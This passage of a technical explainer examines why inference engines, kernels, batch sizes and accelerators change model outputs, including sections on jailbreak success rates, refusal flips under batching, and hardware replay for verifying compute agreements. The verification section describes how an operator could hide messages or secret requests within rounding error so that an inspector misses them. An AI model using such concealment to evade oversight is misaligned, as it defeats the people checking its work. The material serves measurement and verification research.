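Pape and colleagues also switched off individual optimisations to see which ones affected the scores. The table shows the largest change they found for each cause, up or down, in percentage points.

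| Cause | GSM8K | GPQA | Can an operator correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra start token | 8.34 | 4.55 | Yes, by making sure the prompt has only one |
| Repetition penalty | 11.67 | 2.02 | Yes, by setting it to 1.0 |
| Prefix caching | 1.06 | 3.54 | Yes, but repeated prompts take longer |
| CUDA graphs | 0.15 | 1.52 | Yes, at a cost in speed |
| LMDeploy's tie-breaking | 0.45 | 3.54 | Only by changing the engine's code |
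| Sums kept in fp32 (llama.cpp, Ollama) | Not isolated | Not isolated | Only by replacing kernels |

Prefix caching changes results because the engine processes a prompt in pieces and so adds numbers in a different order. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the engine replays as a unit, which saves the time of launching each operation separately. Verma measured 38% lower throughput for Qwen3-8B without CUDA graphs.

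None of these numerical changes consistently raised or lowered scores. Turning off prefix caching raised the distilled DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points in Ollama but lowered it by half a point in llama.cpp. The researchers also compared the engines' internal values layer by layer and found that small differences built up from one layer to the next, with no single layer responsible.

The GPQA gaps for the Qwen3 models could have arisen without any engine being better than another. Suppose, for illustration, that any two programs differ in correctness on 20 of the 198 questions, and that each difference is equally likely to favour either one. The net difference between two programs then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 questions. Among six programs, the best and worst would typically be about eight questions apart, or 4 points, which matches the gap for Qwen3 4B. The GPQA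 scores for Llama 3.1 8B are even weaker evidence of a difference between engines, because they range from 22 to 26%, about what guessing among four options would give.

An operator can remove the large, one-sided effects by matching the engines' settings. The small effects persist as long as the engines use different kernels, but they seem to change which questions a model answers correctly more than they lower the total. They still matter to anyone ranking two models that score half a point apart on a small benchmark.

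Engineers can remove numerical differences between two specific programs if they have a strong reason. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to calculate weight updates, so a mismatch between the two can disturb training. In a November 2026 post, vLLM advises developers to align the two programs' kernels bit for bit. This takes deliberate work and makes only that pair of programs agree.

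### Jailbreak success on 100 requests

Pape and colleagues found the 8.9-point spread in the success of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals) when they tested the distilled DeepSeek model on *JailbreakBench* (2024), a set of 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. GPT-4o mini judged the replies. With vLLM, jailbreaks succeeded 51.8% of the time against the DeepSeek model and 2% against Llama 3.1 8B.

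With 100 requests, 8.9 points is about nine requests. How much that means depends on how many individual outcomes changed, which the summary figures don't show. If nine changed and all went the same way, chance would produce such a one-sided result about once in 250 tries. If 25 changed, 17 one way and 8 the other, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in nine tries. Given how often this model's mathematics answers changed, 25 is plausible. The 8.9-point gap is also the widest of the 15 between pairs of the six programs, so it looks more impressive than a typical one.

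The twelve seeds do not enlarge the sample, because each run used the same 100 requests. vLLM's rate varied by ±1.1 points between seeds. This variation probably came from the judge, because the same model and engine gave constant scores on the mathematics, science and programming tests.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists the information needed to check such a result: whether success means any non-refusal or only useful help with the harmful goal, whether the percentage counts single answers or the best of several attempts, and the exact version and settings of each attack. In their short account of the test, Pape and colleagues give neither the attack nor the criterion for success.

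The result is not evidence that one engine is safer, and it does not estimate the effect on other models. Establishing either would require several models of intermediate vulnerability, more requests, matched settings and a published outcome for every request on every engine.

### Two attention kernels in one engine

The engine's name does not fully identify the program. vLLM can calculate attention with FlashAttention or FlashInfer, two kernel libraries that implement the same formula but divide the work differently on the GPU. Verma changed only this choice in vLLM 0.11.0, using greedy decoding and 256 GSM8K prompts.

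| Comparison | Longest answer allowed | Prompts with different text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one library against the other | 256 tokens | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, one library against the other | 512 tokens | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one library against the other | 256 tokens | 39.1% |
| Mistral-7B, one library against the other | 256 tokens | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, same library run again | Not given | 0.86% |

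As the last row shows, repeating a run with the same library changed fewer than one text in a hundred, so ordinary run-to-run variation cannot explain the differences in the other rows. For Qwen3-8B, the two versions of an answer typically diverged around the 224th character, a few sentences in.

Accuracy at the longer limit was 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of six questions. Verma rightly declines to rank the libraries from this difference, since the same model's accuracy barely changed in his prefix-caching test even though a similar share of texts changed. He did not repeat the accuracy comparison on other questions, so it remains unclear whether the choice of library affects quality.

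### Changes between releases

An upgrade can change the defaults and the kernels at once. vLLM's releases give several examples:

- Version 0.8.0, in early 2025, replaced the core of the engine. According to Red Hat (2025), the new core also switched on prefix caching by default.
- The same release changed where sampling settings come from. The notes for vLLM 0.8.0 list among the breaking changes that the engine now takes defaults such as temperature from the model's own configuration file.
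- vLLM 0.20.0 contained 752 code changes and moved to CUDA 13.0, PyTorch 2.11 and version 5 of transformers.
- vLLM 0.29.0 switched on FlashInfer's method of adding up partial results from several GPUs, with a setting to turn it off.

The second change could have altered a service even if its operator edited nothing. Suppose the kettle shop ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on a vLLM server and left sampling settings out of its requests. By Masoudian and colleagues' list of defaults, the upgrade would have lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 and introduced a repetition penalty of 1.1, while the hash of the weights stayed the same. A program that builds its own settings object can still get the old neutral values, as Masoudian and colleagues' program did in version 0.8.5, so two users of the same release may have different defaults.

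These notes document changed settings and components, which is weaker evidence than a measured change in answers. *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a post on vLLM's forum, does report a measured effect. A developer's automated reinforcement-learning tests gave worse results after an upgrade. The developer suspected the cause was a change in the reported logprobs, which the engine now calculated after applying the temperature and removing unlikely tokens. A training program built for the earlier kind of logprob would then learn from slightly wrong numbers, even if the generated text were perfect. But the upgrade also moved the engine to a newer PyTorch, so the post doesn't establish the cause.

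Engine developers receive many reports of faults that don't cause a crash. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reported issues in vLLM and SGLang in which the engine kept running but its output was wrong or inconsistent. In 43.8% of them, the text looked normal and only benchmark accuracy had dropped. Kernel bugs caused 24.5% of the issues. An earlier survey of five engines, *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), found that over 35% of bugs had symptoms other than a crash. Both studies include only faults that somebody noticed, so the true share of faults that don't cause a crash is probably higher.

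Frequent releases also make comparisons go out of date quickly. Pape and colleagues tested vLLM 0.10.2, and some of the kernels and defaults they measured may have changed by 0.29.0. However, Verma found that prefix caching changed about half of Qwen3-8B's texts in vLLM 0.11.0 and nearly as many in 0.23, although the two tests differed in other ways.

### How rarely papers name the engine

Researchers can allow for these differences only if they know which engine produced a result. Pape and colleagues checked more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 9,018 papers in which the researchers had run open models themselves.

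Of these papers, 2,257 offered no code, and only 820 of them (36%) named the engine in the text. Readers of the other 1,437, about one in six of all the relevant papers, had no way to find out which engine was used. Another 460 papers linked to a GitHub repository that was deleted, empty or without code, and 180 of those named the engine. A further 1,778 published code but no list of dependencies.

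The exact counts are uncertain because a language model classified the papers. When the researchers checked 50 papers by hand at each stage, they agreed with 88% of the model's decisions about relevance and 94% of those about engines. The gap is too large for such errors to explain. The survey gives no overall rate because the researchers did not report how many papers with working code named the engine in the text.

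For models that researchers run themselves, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting:

- the engine and its version;
- the exact model file and number format;
- the hardware;
- the decoding settings, and how the prompt template was applied;
- any optimisations that were on, ideally with a container or a pinned list of dependencies.

Their list for hosted models includes the provider, the date and any identifier the service returns. They ask leaderboards to run each model on both a reference program and a fast engine and publish the difference. They also want engine developers to offer a slower, deterministic mode for scientific work.

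Verma's results suggest adding the attention library and the state of the prefix cache to the record. He also advises deciding beforehand what has to stay the same. An investigator who must replay a conversation exactly needs identical tokens, and so needs nearly every detail of the set-up. A shop that upgrades its engine mainly needs to know whether the assistant still answers questions about returns correctly, and it can test this by running the same questions through both versions.

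Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every question alongside the average, which may be the most useful of their recommendations and takes the least effort. Per-question results would show whether a five-point gap consists of ten losses or of forty losses and thirty gains. They would also have let readers judge the 8.9-point difference in jailbreak success.

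## One prompt in different batches: kernels and refusals

An operator can keep the engine, the model and the GPU fixed and still get different greedy answers to the same prompt. The kettle customer's question might share a batch with three other requests in the morning and sixty in the evening, and the engine may run different kernels for the two batch sizes. The compiler fault in Claude's service also depended on batch size, but here every component works as intended.

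### Why thread timing is mostly not the cause

The common explanation, that cores finish in a random order, does hold for kernels that use atomic adds. In these kernels, each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The hardware ensures that the total includes every result but does not fix the order in which they are added.

However, Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model's forward pass, the computation that turns text into logits, usually contains no atomic adds. A batch often has enough rows for each core to compute whole sums by itself. When a kernel splits a sum, it can store the partial results and combine them in a fixed order with little loss of speed. In language models, atomic adds matter mainly in the backward pass of attention, which runs only during training.

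Two short programs illustrate the difference. The first multiplies the same pair of bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets identical bits every time. The second multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplies only the first row by that other matrix. The first row of the result should mathematically be the same both times, but the two versions differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms reached a million. Running the second program again gives the same discrepancy.

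A server is therefore deterministic in a narrow sense, because exactly the same set of requests would produce the same replies. But a customer controls only her own request, and other people's requests determine the batch size, which affects the order of addition. Servers that run on CPUs or TPUs have the same problem.

### Three operations that add long lists

Most operations in a model treat each number separately, so the rest of the batch cannot affect them. The exceptions on a single GPU are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all add up long lists of numbers. To make these operations batch-invariant, engineers have to keep the order of addition for each request the same, whatever the batch size.

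Normalisation rescales a token's internal values by their root mean square, so it adds up their squares. In a large batch, each core processes whole tokens and computes each sum from start to finish. With only four tokens, most cores would be idle, so a fast kernel divides each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The simplest fix is never to divide the sum. This wastes some capacity, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

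In matrix multiplication, a kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to fully occupy a large GPU, so libraries may also divide the sums within each tile, a method called split-K. For small batches, libraries may switch to different hardware instructions, which can add the numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every batch size. Its kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's cuBLAS.

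Attention is harder because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and the engine keeps data about those tokens in a cache. Some kernels process cached and new tokens separately. If such a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, it needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones, whereas the same 128 tokens without a cache would fill exactly four. The rounding then depends on how much of the prompt the engine had already processed. Adding the new tokens to the cache before the sum begins removes this difference.

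During generation, each request has only one new token to process at each step, which leaves little work to share among the GPU's cores. Kernels therefore split a long context across the cores, a method called split-KV, and usually set the number of pieces to keep the GPU busy. A context of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece, so with a size of 256, the same context always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

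### A thousand greedy answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab gave the language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

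In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on answers that can be right or wrong by running the 1,319 GSM8K problems through SGLang, on its standard settings, at three levels of load.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems where the text changed with load | 790 | 484 |
| Problems where the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Accuracy at the three loads | 93.71%, 93.93%, 94.01% | 94.69%, 94.92%, 94.62% |

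Load changed the wording of 60% of Qwen's answers and the result of 2.5%. Accuracy barely changed because gains and losses nearly cancelled, as in the comparisons between engines.

### What deterministic modes cost

Thinking Machines Lab also timed 1,000 short replies from the smaller Qwen3-8B. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42. Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced a deterministic mode for SGLang that was 34% slower on average. In one test of 50 trials, ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, and the new mode produced one. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

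Both engines now document such a mode and leave it off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature, but lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. Its mode at first required an NVIDIA H100 or a similarly recent chip, and now also supports older NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel ones. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* covers three attention libraries, but FlashInfer, one of the three, cannot use prefix caching in this mode.

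The slowdown has been greater on larger models. Xin and colleagues tested both modes and their own system, Detent, with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100 GPUs. The first two rows below compare total running time, and the others compare the median time per output token.

| Test | Mode | Time relative to the ordinary engine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | vLLM with invariant kernels, Qwen3-8B | 1.6 |
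| LMSYS, 2025 | SGLang deterministic, Qwen3-8B | 1.3 on average |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | SGLang deterministic, larger models | 1.6 to 6.3 |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | vLLM batch-invariant, larger models | 2.8 to 10.3 |
| Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Detent in either engine, larger models | 1.01 to 1.22 |

The highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. When the researchers kept each mode within its own capacity, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they describe.

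The built-in modes are slow because they use one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are batch-invariant once the engine has chosen them. The batch affects the result through the code that chooses the kernel, which may, for example, read the number of tokens in the batch. Detent analyses that code to find the smallest set of values it must hold constant, then tunes them for the expected traffic. For Llama-3.1-70B, six values were enough. Processing can slow down if the traffic changes. Settings tuned for chat took up to 4.2 times as long on long documents. The timings come from Detent's own developers.

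Other designs avoid invariant kernels for most of the work. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a deterministic result, the whole batch's throughput fell by 56%. It proposes generating text with the fast kernels, checking it with a fixed order of addition, and discarding any tokens that differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant size, so most kernels need only position invariance, meaning a request's place in the batch does not affect its result. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses batch-invariant kernels in both training and inference, and its developer reports minimal overhead.

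Batch-invariant kernels do not keep outputs the same when an operator spreads the model over a different number of GPUs, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. The built-in modes can also fail. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's mode gave different random samples from the same seed in all 20 tests in which one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p. An operator who needs exact repeatability should therefore test with the mixture of requests that the server receives.

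### Learning from a slightly different model

Rounding differences also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many problems, a program scores the answers, and a trainer adjusts the model's weights to make tokens from good answers more probable. In on-policy training, the answers come from the model being trained. But in practice, the sampler, the engine that generates the answers, uses different kernels from the trainer, so the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

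Call the sampler's probability for a token q and the trainer's p. The trainer computes the gradient of log p, the direction in which to move the weights to make the token more likely. It multiplies this by the advantage, a measure of how much better than average the answer was. If the tokens really come from p, the gradients average to zero:

Σ p ∇log p = Σ ∇p = ∇1 = 0

A reward that is the same for every token therefore has no effect on average. If the tokens come from q, the average is Σ q ∇log p, which is generally not zero. In the simplest case, one logit decides between two tokens. The gradient is 1 − p when the sampler draws the first token and −p when it draws the second, so the average is

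q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

If the trainer gives the first token a probability of p = 0.50 and the sampler gives it q = 0.52, the update favours that token by 0.02 times the advantage, even if both tokens lead to equally good answers. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this extra term pulls the trainer towards the sampler's probabilities where the expected advantage is positive and pushes it away where it is negative. The error is a bias, so it does not average out over many tokens.

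*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such a small bias can ruin a training run. The researchers built VeXact, a sampler that uses the same kernels as the trainer, so its probabilities are bit-identical to the trainer's. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems twice, once with VeXact and once with ordinary vLLM. The vLLM run improved at first but began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

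That comparison used one random seed. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and a different training method, the result held for three seeds. In those runs the average difference between the two programs was small, but for a few tokens the logprobs differed by about 1.0, so one program assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did. All the main experiments used mathematics, so the effect on other kinds of training is less certain.

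The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the sampler and trainer sometimes chose different sub-networks, which greatly increased the largest disagreements between them.

Developers can remove the mismatch between trainer and sampler or correct for it. Removing it requires identical kernels, and vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that these made training 2.4 times slower. Xin and colleagues report that Detent took at most 1.18 times as long as an ordinary set-up. Developers can also reduce the mismatch by using fp16 instead of bf16, or by making the trainer use the same sub-networks as the sampler.

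Corrections leave both programs unchanged. Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by p/q, so a token that the sampler drew too often counts for less. Because this ratio can become very large, developers usually cap it. Score centering subtracts the average gradient under the sampler, which is the q − p term in the example above. In the VeXact experiments, capping the ratio and also discarding answers with a large total mismatch came close to the result with identical kernels. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, training collapsed without a correction but went smoothly with either importance sampling or bitwise agreement between the two programs, so exact agreement may not always be worth its drawbacks.

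The right correction depends on what causes the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps with two kinds of altered sampler. One stored its weights in a coarser 8-bit format, and the other kept its original weights while the trainer updated its own. The table gives accuracy on 64 test problems. Training with a matched sampler reached 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Out-of-date sampler |
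|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

A coarser number format, such as 8-bit, adds a roughly constant bias, and centering removes most of it. When the weights are out of date, the error grows with every update, and centering alone becomes less effective. An engine upgrade that changes only the kernels should have an effect similar to that of the 8-bit format, but with a smaller error.

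### Does batching change refusals?

Rounding can tip a borderline refusal, so a change of batch size might too. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, greedy decoding and batches of up to 32 requests. The safety items included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that test for bias. The capability items, which served as a control, were questions about knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Under automatic scoring, the label, such as "refused" or "complied", changed on 0.51% of safety items and 0.14% of capability items.

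A human reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 to be genuine. In most of the others, the automatic scorer had made a mistake, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different outcome. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%, or one item in 600. That is almost the same as the uncorrected rate for capability items, so much of the original gap may be due to how hard it is to score refusals automatically.

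A larger study of 15 models supports this reading. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so batching did not generally affect safety more than capability. Changes from complying to refusing outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, but the scoring was again automatic, so the higher rates are probably overestimates. Models whose text changed more also tended to have more safety changes (a correlation of 0.909). This is partly because a label can change only if the text does, but measuring text changes still gives operators an easy way to find fragile models.

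Kadadekar also asked whether it matters which other requests are in the batch. The study found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the corrected rate in the first study. Of the 31 outcomes that changed direction, 28 became less safe. Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, so the question remains open.

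Kadadekar reran 55 items whose labels had changed in the first study, using vLLM on an H100. With standard kernels, 22 labels and 25 texts changed, but none changed with batch-invariant kernels. This shows that the changes on this set-up came from batch-dependent kernels. The 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals change in general, because Kadadekar had selected these items for being unstable.

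Batch-invariant kernels make a safety test more informative, because a refusal recorded on a quiet test machine will recur on a busy server if the software, hardware and settings are the same. They do not make the model safer, since a borderline prompt may now get the harmful reply every time.

All of this evidence comes from one author's workshop paper, and the corrected rate depends on one reviewer's judgement. Most of the models were small, and the kernel test covered one version of vLLM on one type of GPU. The experiments used greedy decoding. Many chat services instead sample at random, which probably changes borderline refusals more often than batching does. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals at the batch setting the service will use, with ordinary questions as a control. Quantisation (storing the weights in fewer bits) is worth testing first, because companion studies on the same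 software found that it had much larger effects.

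## Moving a model to another accelerator

Moving a model to a different accelerator can change the kernels, the compiled program, some default settings and the circuits that do the arithmetic at once. The person running the model may not know it has moved. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, read 28 guides that computing centres publish for users of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Seven of the guides let the same job run on any of several GPU types, or suggest CPUs when the GPUs are busy, but none warns that this can change the result.

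### AlphaFold 3 on six platforms

AlphaFold 3 starts each prediction from random numbers, which the user can fix by choosing a seed. For each seed it produces five candidate structures and ranks them by a confidence score. Pazienza ran the same weights, inputs and seeds on two generations of Google's TPU (v5e and v6e), three NVIDIA GPUs (L4, A100 and H100) and an Intel CPU. The main test set had 60 proteins, each with a small molecule, or ligand, attached. Five seeds per protein gave 300 predictions on each accelerator.

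A difference between two chips is hard to interpret if results also vary between compilations on the same chip. Pazienza therefore compiled the model twice on each chip and compared the two runs. On both TPUs, all 1,500 candidate structures were identical. On the L4, recompiling changed the top-ranked structure in 7.3% of predictions. This is probably because XLA, when it compiles for a GPU, times several kernels and keeps the fastest, and its choice can vary when two are about equally fast. Switching off this timing removed the differences. A lockfile cannot prevent them, because XLA chooses again at each compilation even when the packages are the same.

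The last column below subtracts the recompilation rate, using the higher rate where the two chips differ.

| Platforms compared | Top-ranked structure changed | Excess over recompiling |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e and TPU v6e | 18.0% | 18.0 points |
| TPU v6e and L4 | 20.7% | 13.3 points |
| L4 and CPU | 19.2% | 11.8 points |
| H100 and A100 | 20.7% | 10.7 points |
| L4 and A100 | 12.0% | 2.0 points, within chance |

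The TPU pair is the cleanest comparison because both chips used the same compiler version and precision settings. The compiler still produced a different program for each chip.

These changes rarely affected whether a prediction was successful. Pazienza counts a prediction as successful if the ligand lies within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its measured position and the structure passes a set of validity checks. Switching between the two TPUs changed success in 3.7% of predictions, compared with 9.7% for a new seed on the same TPU. When the top-ranked structure differed between the TPUs, the two ligand positions were typically 0.18 ångströms apart. Across nine comparisons, Pazienza found 39 cases in which both the top structure and its success changed. In 33 of them, the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its measured position both times, and only the result of a check on the ligand's distance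 from the protein changed.

The ranking changes easily because the top two candidates often have almost the same score. Their scores typically differed by 0.0012, while moving between TPUs typically shifted a score by 0.0003. The top structure changed in 38.3% of the fifth of predictions with the closest scores, compared with 6.7% of the fifth with the widest gaps. This pattern resembles near ties between tokens in a language model, but Pazienza planned the analysis after seeing the results.

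With more seeds, AlphaFold 3's top-ranked structure differed more often between the v5e and the L4. It differed in 26.4% of cases with one seed and 48.3% with twenty, presumably because a larger pool has more candidates with scores close to the best. Pazienza recommends reporting every candidate within 0.001 of the best score, which would mean reporting more than one structure for about 54% of predictions.

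Computing more precisely is a more thorough remedy. AlphaFold 3 runs its largest component, the trunk, in bf16. When the trunk ran in fp32 and matrix multiplications ran at their highest precision, every pair of the five accelerators agreed on the top structure in at least 98.0% of predictions. Neither change was enough alone. Predictions took about 1.5 times as long and were no better, with a success rate of 70.7% on every accelerator, compared with 70.0 to 71.0% before. A setting that forces deterministic operations added less time, 3 to 18% on the GPUs. It made recompiled runs identical on the L4 and, in a smaller test on ten proteins, on the A100 and H100. But it did not make different chips agree. The L4 and v6e, for example, still differed in 21.0% of predictions.

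### Why two chips round differently

All of these differences can occur on working hardware. One cause is that numerical libraries use different kernels on different chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found no obvious pattern in how NVIDIA's cuBLAS selects kernels, so it catalogued the selections for each GPU type.

NVIDIA's GPUs multiply small blocks of numbers in units called tensor cores. An A100 tensor core working in bf16 adds eight products to a running total in one operation. It lines up all nine numbers with the largest and cuts off any digits too small for a fixed window. In a simplified decimal example, the running total is 1,000 and the window ends at whole numbers. Eight products of 0.4 each become 0, and the total stays at 1,000. A chip whose window includes one decimal place gets 1,003.2. The number of products and the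 width of the window vary between GPU generations, and software cannot change them because they are built into the circuit.

A chip can also combine a multiplication and an addition into one step, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps two digits and calculates 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2. In separate steps, the product 1.21 rounds to 1.2 and the answer is 0. A fused step doesn't round the product before subtracting, so the answer is 0.01. The compiler usually decides which operations to fuse, so a new compiler version can change the result on the same chip. GPUs also approximate exponentials and square roots with built-in tables that vary between chip designs, so those results differ too.

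Default precision can matter more than other differences between accelerators. When a JAX program requested an fp32 matrix multiplication without specifying a precision, Pazienza's TPUs used bf16, the GPUs used TF32 and the CPU used true fp32. TF32 is an NVIDIA format with the range of fp32 but only 10 mantissa bits, the same number as fp16.

PyTorch's developers changed this kind of default on GPUs already in use. According to PyTorch's documentation, versions 1.7 to 1.11 used TF32 by default for fp32 matrix multiplications on GPUs that support it, starting with the A100. Version 1.12 switched to full fp32 but kept TF32 for convolutions, which are common in image models. An operator who upgraded from 1.11 to 1.12 got slower, more precise multiplications from the same weights on the same GPU. A model running in bf16 would not have changed. The operator could restore the old behaviour with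 one line of code, but a lockfile would record only the new version number.

A numerical setting can have the same effect on different chips. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examines automated decisions about people under several such settings. In one small neural network, the TF32 setting changed the same five decisions on both an H100 and an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

The same chip can also give different answers through different software. Programs can use a GPU through interfaces such as CUDA and Vulkan. *JET* (2026) reports that switching between these two on a single RTX 4090 changed 12 to 16 of 570 answers, depending on the model. Under Vulkan, the RTX 4090 also gave different answers from an Intel GPU, mainly because the Intel GPU could not use one of Vulkan's matrix features. Someone who compared only the two GPUs might have attributed the difference to their arithmetic circuits,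 though it came mainly from software support.

### Replaying a computation to check the hardware

Rounding differences make results harder to reproduce, but they also leave evidence of how a computer produced an output. Cankaya, of the AI-risk non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to use this evidence to enforce agreements between rival states to restrain AI development. An inspector would rerun some of an operator's recorded computations and compare the results. The results would have to match exactly, because an operator could hide messages or unreported work in any permitted error.

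To find out what an exact match requires, Cankaya ran the same 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPU models. The model's internal values were identical across all ten runs on each GPU. The table shows the distance between the values from different GPUs, where zero would mean they were identical.

| | A100 | A40 | H100 or H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A40 | 0.496 | | |
| H100 or H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | |
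| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 |

Two versions of the A100 with different connectors gave exactly the same results. Two versions of the H100 also matched each other and the H200, which has different memory but the same tensor cores. However, GPUs from the same NVIDIA generation don't always match. The A100 and A40 are both from the Ampere generation, but they have different compute capabilities (the number NVIDIA gives to each version of its chip design), and their results differed. An inspector can therefore use an exact match to identify the kind of tensor core an operator used, but not to distinguish an H100 from an H200.

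To repeat a result exactly, the inspector needs to know:

- the GPU model;
- the exact weights, in the number format the operator used;
- how the operator divided the model among GPUs;
- the versions of all relevant software, and any custom kernels;
- the batch size at every step.

Software versions matter only when they change a kernel. On an A100, moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, but internal values differed by 1 to 5% between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1. A few kernels cannot be replayed exactly because they use atomic adds. Among the models Cankaya tested with their usual kernels, only Kimi-K2-Thinking had this problem.

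False claims are harder to detect when the inspector lacks the type of GPU the operator used. Cankaya measured which false claims a replay would reveal if the operator used an A100 and the inspector an H100, or the reverse in some tests. The ratio below is the distance between the claim and the replay divided by the distance that the change of GPU causes on its own. When the ratio is near 1, the inspector cannot distinguish the false claim from the effect of changing GPUs.

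| What the operator misreported | Ratio | Visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Method of compressing weights to 4 bits | 26.7 | Yes |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | Yes |
| Batch size | 1.08 | No |
| One optimised kernel, on or off | 0.99 | No |
| Number of GPUs sharing the model | 0.90 | No |

The batch size is the most worrying of these, since an operator could add secret requests to a batch and the effects of the hardware would hide the difference. An inspector can avoid this by using a GPU with the same tensor cores as the operator's. Alves and colleagues require something similar in their commercial scheme, where an operator loses a deposit if its answer does not match the rerun.

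Cankaya built a program that imitates the rounding of several GPUs on a CPU. In almost all cases, it matched the outputs of the tested parts of Qwen3-4B bit for bit on four GPU types. The exception was short prompts on the H100, where cuBLAS sometimes used a proprietary kernel that the program did not model. With a 100-token prompt, 37.9% of the values in one layer differed.

The program is slow, but an inspector can work from a small sample. If an operator misreports a share p of its records, the chance of finding at least one among k randomly chosen records is

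1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the chance is 96%, no matter how many records exist. Cankaya estimates that this would take roughly 30 CPUs or more running for a day.

Even with exact replay, an inspector could miss a slightly misstated batch size, because neighbouring sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results. Batch-invariant kernels, which make a service reproducible for its customers, would hide the batch size from an inspector altogether. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use kernels that are not batch-invariant.

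### When the chip matters

Whether a new chip matters depends mainly on how the output is used. Averages over many short answers are fairly safe, but a small difference is more likely to matter in a long answer, a small test or a result judged against a pass mark.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment illustrates the effect of output length. They tested 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Their most variable reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME 2024, and the length of its answers to a single question had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write out long reasoning, the standard deviations were only 1.7 points and 211 tokens. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048, so the reasoning models' outputs had far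 more places to diverge.

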